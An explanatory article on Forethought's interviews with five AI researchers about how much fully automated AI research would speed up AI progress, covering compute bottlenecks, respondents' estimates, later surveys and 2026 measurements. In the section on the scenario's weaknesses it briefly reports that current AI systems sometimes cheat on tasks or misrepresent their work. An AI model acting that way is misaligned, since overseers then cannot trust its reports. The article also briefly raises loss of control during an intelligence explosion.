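# Forethought's Interviews with AI Researchers on Whether AI Could Speed Up AI Progress

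## What did the study ask, and of whom?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is an interview study about what would happen to AI progress if AI took over all the research at an AI company. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about that scenario. Most thought computing power for experiments would be the main limit, and the authors summarize the estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster than the recent pace.

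AI systems get better broadly because developers train them with more computing power, or compute, and because software improves. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define software broadly to include algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks), techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers, and scaffolding (the prompts, tools and programs that developers build around a model so that it can do more without retraining). They assume that compute and software have each supplied about half of recent progress. Software progress is the improvement developers would get with compute fixed, and overall AI progress is the improvement they get from both.

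Finding better software itself takes two inputs, cognitive labour and experiment compute. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to a model's architecture would make it learn faster. Cognitive labour is the thinking, planning and programming needed to develop the change. Testing it means training one model with the change and another without it, often at several sizes, which uses chips for hours or weeks. The compute used for these tests is experiment compute. It is separate from the compute used for a new model's final training run and the compute used to run finished models for users, but a company has to divide one stock of chips among all three.

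If AI can supply the cognitive labour, better AI can do more and better research, which improves the software and produces still better AI. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress through this loop, with no need for more hardware. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, trace the general idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good in 1966. Software gets most of the attention now because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think such an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also leave society too little time to guard against AI-assisted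 attacks or a loss of control over the AI systems.

The AI that would close the loop is called ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). It could fully replace the human researchers at an AI company. AI R&D is the research and engineering that improves AI systems. The interviews were about the first years after a company has ASARA.

### The scenario

The interviewer asked each respondent to imagine that their company had gained 30 AI copies of every employee. Each copy was exactly as able as the person it replaced but worked 30 times as fast. It could do anything that person could do with a computer and an internet connection, including writing papers and talking to colleagues. Together, the copies could do 900 times as much cognitive work as the human staff. A company of 1,000 people would have 30,000 copies, each able to do a 40-hour week's work in 80 minutes.

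The authors chose these figures to make "full automation" concrete, and Davidson and Houlden later used the same ones to define ASARA. Thirty extra colleagues can take on more projects in parallel, but they can also duplicate one another's work. A colleague who thinks 30 times faster can finish a chain of reasoning sooner even when each step depends on the last. The interviews were about how much more research output this 900-fold increase in input would produce.

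In the scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at the rate of the previous several years, as it would have without the copies. The copies ran on additional compute of their own, and the interviewer was prepared to tell anyone who asked that they did not need to hold that part constant.

That last assumption, that the copies have their own supply of chips, removes a trade-off a real company would face, since a chip that is running an AI researcher is not running an experiment. It isolates the effect of a jump in the number of researchers while compute for experiments carries on as before. The answers therefore probably overstate the speed-up for a company that must divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. *Automation of AI R&D* (David Owen, 2024), another interview study, for the research institute Epoch AI, found that three of eight participants worried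 about this trade-off. They were not confident that AI researchers would use compute efficiently, and suggested that companies might prefer to spend spare compute on experiments and larger models.

The assumption looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level in AI research at running costs similar to those of today's systems, a single leading developer could have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The scenario's workforce is 900 times a staff of 1,000, or 900,000, so on that estimate the developer would have enough compute to run it. How many chips would then be left for experiments is a separate question.

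### The interview script

Respondents had already seen the thought experiment by email. The interviewer promised them anonymity and said that no question would require sensitive details. The interviewer also explained that the work was for a fellowship (unnamed in the script) and would appear as a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk.

The first question was about a past project. Each respondent picked a big one of their own, ideally one that had improved AI capabilities and taken at least a month, and estimated how long it would have taken with the copies. They then said what would have stopped it from going faster still. For each bottleneck they named, the interviewer asked whether abundant cognitive labour could get round it. Starting from a finished project is sensible because a researcher can remember how many weeks they spent writing code or waiting for a run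 to finish.

The interviewer then asked whether the copies could have helped in ways other than speed, for instance by doing the same project to a higher standard.

The third question was about the whole field rather than a single project. Respondents estimated how long it would take, with the copies, to make the improvement in AI capabilities that would otherwise take 3, 10 and 30 years. The study's headline range comes from these estimates. Respondents had to account for growth in compute. If the copies make ten years' worth of improvement in three, compute has grown for only three years, and better software has to make up for the missing seven years of growth. Respondents also had to decide whether the copies themselves improve along the way. The script sets the copies' ability at that of the employees they replace and doesn't mention upgrades, but a company that had just made ten years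 of AI progress would be unlikely to keep using its old AI researchers. Two people with the same view of how research works could give quite different figures for the longer periods if they made different assumptions about upgrades.

Then came a list of possible ways round the compute limit. The interviewer went through them one at a time, skipping any that the respondent had already raised:

- experiments that never have bugs
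- better-designed experiments, because the copies spend longer planning them
- experiments at smaller scales wherever possible, with the results extrapolated to large ones
- a better division of chips and people between projects and teams

For each, the respondent said how large the gain might be. The interviewer also asked whether any kind of work could produce massive gains quickly without hitting a bottleneck, and how far capabilities would rise before those gains ran out. If the respondent had no suggestion, the interviewer offered post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning. The interviewer ended by inviting any further thoughts.

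This part of the design favors finding gains over obstacles. The interviewer suggested four ways round the compute limit and one kind of work that might escape it, but left respondents to think of obstacles themselves. People asked to rate a list of possible gains one by one will tend to see some merit in most of them. Under the script, the interviewer could also introduce the list during the third question if a respondent mentioned compute, so some of the five may have had these gains in mind when they estimated the overall pace. Points that respondents raised themselves deserve more weight than suggestions they agreed with, but the published estimates do not distinguish between the two.

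### The sample and the setting

Leibowich is a forecaster who works with Metaculus, Good Judgment and others. Nikola Jurkovic is on the technical staff of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They found all five respondents through their professional networks, so in their view the group best represents researchers who expect AI progress to be relatively quick over the next decade.

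In later interviews, in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues spoke to 25 researchers, including eleven current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine people from universities. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth, so a group with no academics would probably give higher numbers than a mixed one. However, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so this sample may be skewed too. Higher numbers are not necessarily wrong, since people who have worked inside a leading company have seen how its large experiments compete for chips, which most academics have not.

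Five people are too few for a useful average in any case. If one AI researcher in five held a certain view, a random sample of five would miss it about a third of the time, and this sample was not random. The range of 2 to 20 is the spread of a handful of guesses, and nobody could calculate a margin of error for it. The respondents' reasons are useful even in a sample this small. When one respondent remarks that some techniques work only in large models, the strength of the remark depends on the examples behind it, not on whether the other four agree. The study is worth reading for such arguments about how research would speed up and what would slow it down, but not as a measure of what the field thinks.

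The scenario has weaknesses that more interviews would not fix. One respondent thought it highly unlikely that AI researchers would resemble people in everything except speed, and current systems support this view. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, but also that the systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can solve. This unevenness matters for full automation, because a company can replace its last researcher only when AI has caught up with people at whatever AI does worst, and by then it will be well ahead of them at other things. The copies in the scenario only match people's abilities, so in that respect they are weaker than the AI that would actually replace every researcher.

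The scenario also mostly leaves out the world outside the company, and more than one respondent objected to this. A real company could use its AI workers to earn money or acquire chips rather than do research, and it would have to deal with regulators. People might also keep doing some of the work for a while, such as expanding the company's buildings and hardware or meeting stakeholders.

The copies also arrive all at once, whereas real automation is gradual. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. So the "recent pace" against which respondents measured their speed-ups may well have risen by the time a company automates the rest.

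### Timing, and a neighbouring study

Forethought published the study on 1 March 2025, a year after the interviews. Field and colleagues cite a version on SSRN, a preprint server. Readers can easily overlook the delay because the introduction discusses systems that were not public when the respondents gave their answers. In March 2024 no company had released a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the agents of the time were poor at research. Chan and colleagues write that in 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and that the best systems now complete tasks that take hours to days.

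That would invalidate a forecast of when automation will arrive, but it matters less here because respondents took full automation as given and only judged how research responds to more labour. But research has also changed. Much recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed, and anyone describing the typical experiment in early 2024 had less reason to consider this kind of training.

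In a study published in August 2024, Owen took up the preliminary question of which parts of AI research AI would take over, and when. The eight participants were a more mixed group. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two in open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students. In one-hour interviews they described their daily work and commented on sample tests for AI systems, such as fixing a particular kind of error in a codebase. All of them expected AI to take over coding and debugging first, and thought choosing hypotheses and interpreting results would be much harder to hand over. They disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, two expected only modest help, and four fell in between. Two years later, the two optimists' forecast looks most accurate,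 since staff at leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

Those interviews did not cover how automating all those tasks would affect the speed of research. Owen said it was unclear how automating tasks would lead to faster progress on whole projects, because that depends on details such as compute bottlenecks and whether extra output of the same kind remains useful. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked their five respondents about those details.

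## What did the researchers think would still limit progress?

Most of the five respondents expected the main limit to be the time experiments take to run. An AI doing research might think of a promising change to a model in minutes, but the chips would need as long to test it as if a person had thought of it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of thinking and programming and six of waiting for runs to finish. A 900-fold increase in cognitive labour could cut the four weeks to almost nothing, but the project would still take six weeks.

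One respondent told Forethought's interviewer that researchers already have a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinkers would only make the queue longer. Another listed many things left to improve, such as model architectures, training data and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), but said that testing the improvements would still take compute.

At least one respondent heard during the interview that others had also named compute as a limit, so the five answers may not be fully independent. That respondent was glad to hear it, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

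### Where the compute goes

Spending figures support the respondents' view that experiments use a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Chips also sit idle more often during research than during a final run, because jobs fail or researchers stop to debug them. AI systems that work without breaks could put some of that idle time to use.

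Whether a lack of compute is holding research back depends on how well extra cognitive labour can make up for it, so a big budget for experiments does not prove that compute is the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attempt to measure this, but the results were inconclusive.

AI companies also have to split their chips between research and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for R&D and half to run models for users. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for running models. A company that stopped serving customers could therefore at most about double its research compute, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

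### Wasting fewer experiments

If compute is scarce, AI labour helps mainly by getting more knowledge out of each hour of chip time. One way is to avoid running experiments with bugs in them, though even perfect code would not make a run itself any shorter. Respondents thought the gain depended on what counts as a bug. Plain coding errors waste little time in large experiments, because developers usually catch most of them in small-scale tests first. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, tends to have more bugs and would benefit more.

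A bug, defined broadly, can be a conceptual mistake as well as a coding error. A researcher might misunderstand a problem, design an experiment around that misunderstanding and realise the mistake only on seeing the results, which wastes compute even if the code works. One respondent thought that avoiding these subtler errors would bring a significant gain. This seems plausible even though the copies in the scenario have no better judgement than the people they replace, because they would have far more time to debate a question while the experiment waited for compute.

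Respondents disagreed more about whether the copies could choose and design better experiments. One said that doing this almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". A sceptical respondent thought that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that past experiments give little guidance about what to try next. But one respondent thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, and that the AI workforce might pick more of those. Another suggestion was that AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and pass ideas quickly around the whole research community.

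These views conflict only if researchers can recognise the most valuable experiments in advance. If they can't, a company has to run more experiments to find the rare successes, so compute still limits its progress. Current practice gives little evidence either way, because people still choose most of the experiments. OpenAI's figures for January to August 2026, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, show that researchers gave its coding agents longer and more complex tasks, but rarely high-level planning.

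### Running the company better

One view was that dividing chips and staff better between projects would help little, since companies already work hard to set priorities and use their chips efficiently, especially in large experiments.

Another respondent expected large gains from better organisation. In human companies, some teams do work of questionable value because their interests differ from the company's, and executives can take in only so much information. A company of AI workers could have many more supervisors, and workers that are copies of the same model might coordinate more easily. But the respondent suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that people run even when the company is badly organised.

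The size of an AI workforce could also slow progress. One respondent worried that the work might be hard to divide, or that the AI researchers would "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code. Human software projects sometimes slow down as they add engineers, and an AI project would add thousands of workers. The respondents were guessing, since nobody had run such an organisation and researching AI had given them no special expertise in management.

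### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Developers already test many ideas on small models first. Writing the code for these tests tends to take longer than running them, so developers could run many more if coding became much faster. This has started to happen. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model, and in two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a larger, though still fairly small, model 11% faster to train. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired more compute, so AI agents may not account for the whole increase.

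Some methods work only at large scale, so small tests can miss them. One respondent gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the higher-rated ones. The respondent said it may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, but it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tested it only on models the size of GPT-2 might have dropped it. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the smallest scale that still gives an informative result, and one respondent thought AI might have "better-calibrated intuitions" about what to try at large scale.

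*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the objection some historical support. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various improvements from that period. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could account for a reduction of less than 100-fold.

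They traced most of the missing gains to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. Extending their trends to 2023 compute budgets gave a total factor of 3,360, with 88% of it on a logarithmic scale coming from these two changes. They conclude that researchers may struggle to identify a transformative idea before committing a lot of compute to it.

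Their own experiments could support a more hopeful view. The transformer needed about 8 or 29 times less compute than the LSTM, depending on the level of performance required, and none of their models had more than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Someone who tested both designs at several small sizes could have seen the transformer's advantage growing. The Chinchilla rule is a better example for the sceptics, since an earlier rule turned out to be wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

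In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) makes a stronger case for small experiments. The transformer's inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. However, the count includes only the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement, so it leaves out failed ideas and later checks at large scale, which probably make up much of a company's backlog.

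How well a small result carries over depends on what the researcher is changing:

- **Model size.** König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of the method change as well.
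- **Training data.** According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a change in data affects large models and models up to 175 times smaller in much the same way, even when the small ones do no better than random guessing. Models 370 times smaller are poor guides.
- **Optimizers.** Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best new optimizers made training 1.4 times faster for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

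Reinforcement learning is the closest modern parallel to the respondent's example, and small experiments have been less useful there. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing methods and found that some methods that look better with little compute do worse with a lot. Stable methods followed a predictable curve. The researchers used the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run to correctly predict how the model would perform after 100,000. This is useful, but it requires completing half of the large run to predict the rest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the compute, with more variable results in coding and planning.

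AI researchers could use small experiments to discard bad ideas, but they would still need large ones because, as König and colleagues point out, small experiments alone cannot establish that a result will hold at a larger scale.

### Work that needs little compute

Some improvements don't need large experiments. One respondent thought abundant AI labour could find much better prompts and scaffolding, which would particularly help with research and software engineering. They also said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's compute and depends more on talent, so AI labour could produce many more specialised models.

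This was a fair description of fine-tuning in early 2024, but reinforcement learning has since increased the compute used in the later stages of training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on its predecessor, o1. Scaffolding and ordinary fine-tuning still take little compute to try, but a company that relied on them alone would miss a large source of recent progress.

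A more ambitious proposal was to have most of the AI workers write training data. Developers would organise many models into what the respondent called a bureaucracy, which would produce better work than any one model could. They would have it work on scientific problems, then train the next model to imitate its output. Copies of the new model would form a better bureaucracy, and the cycle would repeat.

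Training each new model on data written by a bureaucracy of AI models would turn cognitive labour directly into better models, without a separate experiment for every idea. It would still take compute to train each new model and, outside the scenario, to run the models writing the data. The company would also need a way to tell good output from bad, or the next model would learn the bureaucracy's mistakes. Judging output is easier for mathematics and code than for scientific claims that need laboratory tests.

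### Limits beyond research compute

One respondent pointed out that a shortage of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that work on protein folding or the control of fusion reactors needs physical measurements to show whether it is succeeding. Those measurements would be extremely slow compared with the AI workforce, so the respondent thought the AIs might be most useful building laboratories that give faster feedback. The need for physical data limits what AI can do in the world more than it limits research on language models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) later considered the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concluded that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

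Another respondent expected that once the AI researchers had made the easy improvements, further work on algorithms would achieve less and less without more compute. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its efficiency. One of the five was more optimistic and expected a breakthrough comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, with AI labour greatly speeding up the exploratory work. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, a breakthrough like that might not show its full value until companies had more compute.

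That gives a company a strong reason to use its AI labour to get more compute. One respondent expected AI companies to put some of their AI workers on commercially valuable tasks and buy chips with the proceeds. Respondents also suggested that the workers could improve chip design, or earn enough to buy chip companies. AI companies already earn money from AI and spend some of it on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

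In the scenario, the copies increase cognitive labour 900-fold at once, but computing power grows much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Even at that rate, a 900-fold increase would take almost five years.

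## How much faster did they expect AI progress to become?

The appendix to Forethought's study lists each respondent's estimates. The interviewer asked about 3, 10 and 30 years of progress, but only Respondent 1 has an answer for all three. The figures for Respondents 2 and 3 are for other periods. The last column of the table shows the time the progress would normally take divided by the time it would take with the AI copies.

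| Respondent | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed with the copies | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 times; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 |
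| 5 | No figure | 3 years in 1 year; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 times; 5 to 10 |

The published range of 2 to 20 leaves out Respondent 1's expectation that the first three years' worth of progress would come only 1.5 times faster. Respondent 3 gave the figure of 20, and nobody else went above 10. Even 20 is small compared with the 900-fold increase in cognitive labour, so all five expected most of the extra labour to be lost to bottlenecks.

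The study gives no average, so the following figures are calculated from the table. A geometric mean suits numbers this spread out because one very large answer affects it less than it affects an ordinary average. Taking the geometric mean of each person's answers, using the midpoint of any range, and then the geometric mean of the five results gives a speed-up of about 5, or about 3.6 without Respondent 3. An ordinary average of the five results would be about 7. With so few respondents, the choice of method and one person's opinion affect the result as much as anything the group agreed on.

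The single-project figures are mostly close to the overall ones, although they measure different things. A project can't finish before its last experiment does, however many workers it has, while a whole field can also speed up by running more projects at once or choosing better ones. But a company can give one urgent project all the chips it needs, which it can't do for every project. Respondent 3 gave the widest range for a single project. They conservatively estimated that an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, but saw a chance that it would take only two to seven days, roughly 35 to 120 times faster.

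The quality of the work might also improve. One respondent expected the copies to write well-tested, well-documented code and log every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned. This would mainly help whoever did the next project, so an estimate of the speed-up for a single project doesn't include it.

### Would the pace rise or fall?

Three respondents gave answers for more than one period, which shows how they expected the pace to change. Respondent 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take 0.3 years and the next seven years' worth to take another 2.7 to 3.7 years. The speed-up would therefore fall from 10 times to between 1.9 and 2.6 times.

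Respondent 1's answers instead imply that progress would keep accelerating. The pace would be 1.5 times normal for the first three years' worth of progress, 2.3 to 3.5 times normal for the next seven, and 3.3 to 4 times normal for the twenty after that. Respondent 5 also expected acceleration, with the pace rising from 3 to 7 times normal if ten years' worth of progress took two years. But Respondent 5 also allowed that ten years' worth might take only one year, the same time as for three years' worth. That would leave no time for the other seven, so the figures were evidently rough.

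Progress could slow down if the copies quickly use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for more compute, or accelerate if the company keeps replacing its AI workers with better ones. For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, the disagreement over which would happen matters more than the size of the initial speed-up, because an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. The answers can't settle this disagreement, since Respondent 4 described their own estimates as having "very wide bars" and the others may have made different assumptions about upgrades.

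### Do the parts fit the whole?

Respondents also estimated the gain from each of the interviewer's four ways around the compute limit. Multiplying these gains together gives another check on the overall answers.

| Respondent | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better use of chips and staff | All four multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
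| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs | About the same as for bugs | Not possible |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | Little | Not possible |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Respondent 3's gains multiply to at least 400, but the same person expected overall progress to be 20 times faster. Similarly, Respondent 2 named four further gains, each a factor of 2, from changes to architectures, training data, optimizers and mixed-precision training (doing some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster). These multiply to 16, but Respondent 2's overall answer was 3.3.

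Multiplying is misleading partly because the gains overlap. If careful planning leads a company to cancel a pointless experiment, it saves nothing more by removing the bugs from that experiment. Respondent 1's figures show the problem on a small scale. A project that consisted entirely of experiments would go 1.9 times faster if all four gains were independent, but Respondent 1 expected a whole project to go only 1.5 times faster, even with the copies doing all the thinking as well. (If "50% faster" meant taking half the time, the figures would fit.)

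Most of the gains also apply only to the experimental part of a project. The gain from better use of chips and staff is the only one that applies to the whole project. If a project takes four weeks of thinking and six weeks of experiments, making the experiments twice as fast would shorten it from ten weeks to seven, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. This limit matters less in the scenario, because experiments would take up nearly all of a project's time.

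Even if a company really ran twice as many experiments, it might not progress twice as fast, because it tries its most promising ideas first. These reasons can explain why Respondent 3's total was so much lower than the product, but not why it was 20 rather than 5 or 50.

Respondent 5's answers differ in the other direction. The gains from the four workarounds multiply to about 1.5 at most, but the overall estimate was a speed-up of between 3 and 10 times. Respondent 5 must have expected most of the speed-up to come from something else, such as faster coding or better ideas.

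### What other researchers and forecasters expected

Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees how automation would change the rate of progress, but did not ask for a number. They also defined ASARA more loosely, as AI that can contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced models, so not all of their interviewees were picturing a company without human researchers. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and asked some participants to recommend people who would disagree with them. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

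Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. That supports the earlier respondents' emphasis on compute, though many participants did not mention it. More participants, 15 in all, distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. This problem does not arise in Forethought's scenario, which assumes that each copy is as able as the researcher it replaces. A person could therefore doubt that AI will soon automate research and still agree with Respondent 3 about what would happen if it did.

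Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while several academics saw major obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations interviewees gave for this divide: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, staff there have watched progress exceed expectations, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The second explanation would make high estimates from company staff more trustworthy, but the other two would make them less trustworthy.

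In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute". Suppose a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given level of performance. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take four times the old model's compute, so effective compute has grown fourfold. The measure covers both software and hardware, like the overall pace of progress discussed in the interviews.

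The median forecast was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate, and that a big acceleration in the growth of physical compute was unlikely. When told to suppose that AI was outperforming people at month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%.

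In the survey question closest to Forethought's scenario, participants were asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters were much more doubtful. Four of Forethought's five respondents gave answers that imply at least a threefold acceleration, or six years' worth of progress in the first two years. Respondent 4 only just reaches that level, and Respondent 1 falls well short with three years' worth. The AI experts in the pilot and Forethought's respondents therefore broadly agree about what full automation would do, and the low unconditional forecasts partly reflect doubt that it would arrive before 2029. But the survey was small, and some participants interpreted its terms differently.

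### What has happened in 2026

Companies have now automated enough of their research to check whether automation affects its pace. None has replaced all its researchers, so the results are only indirect evidence about the scenario the five respondents imagined.

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Field cites Anthropic's report that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but Anthropic says this probably does not make them eight times as productive. More code speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down, and the five respondents thought that waiting for experiments would be the larger problem.

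Staff surveys are not much better evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its sample size and question framing. METR's previous research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. A researcher may know that a task felt quicker but not how long it would have taken without AI.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, reported no significant speed-up of AI progress in October.

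The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements can both be true, because progress might have slowed without AI's help. But Kavukcuoglu did not say how large the effect was, so his remark cannot be compared with the respondents' estimates.

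OpenAI's models recently began improving much faster on one measure, log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on its own code after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

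This does not show that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If the company fixed its problems and then combined all that human work with compute it had been unable to use well, loss would fall abruptly even without much help from AI. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the timing.

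Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Broader indices of capability do not show the same break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use longer output, which could keep the improvement in pretraining from showing up in those indices.

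METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on research. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, which used an index combining many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

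METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80% figure is a judgement, and outsiders cannot check much of its basis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Here too, the speedup may have a cause other than AI assistance. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, well before AI agents could have done much of the research. Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist (2024), notes in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to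 the acceleration in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about what has kept the pace high since.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) agrees with METR. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has.

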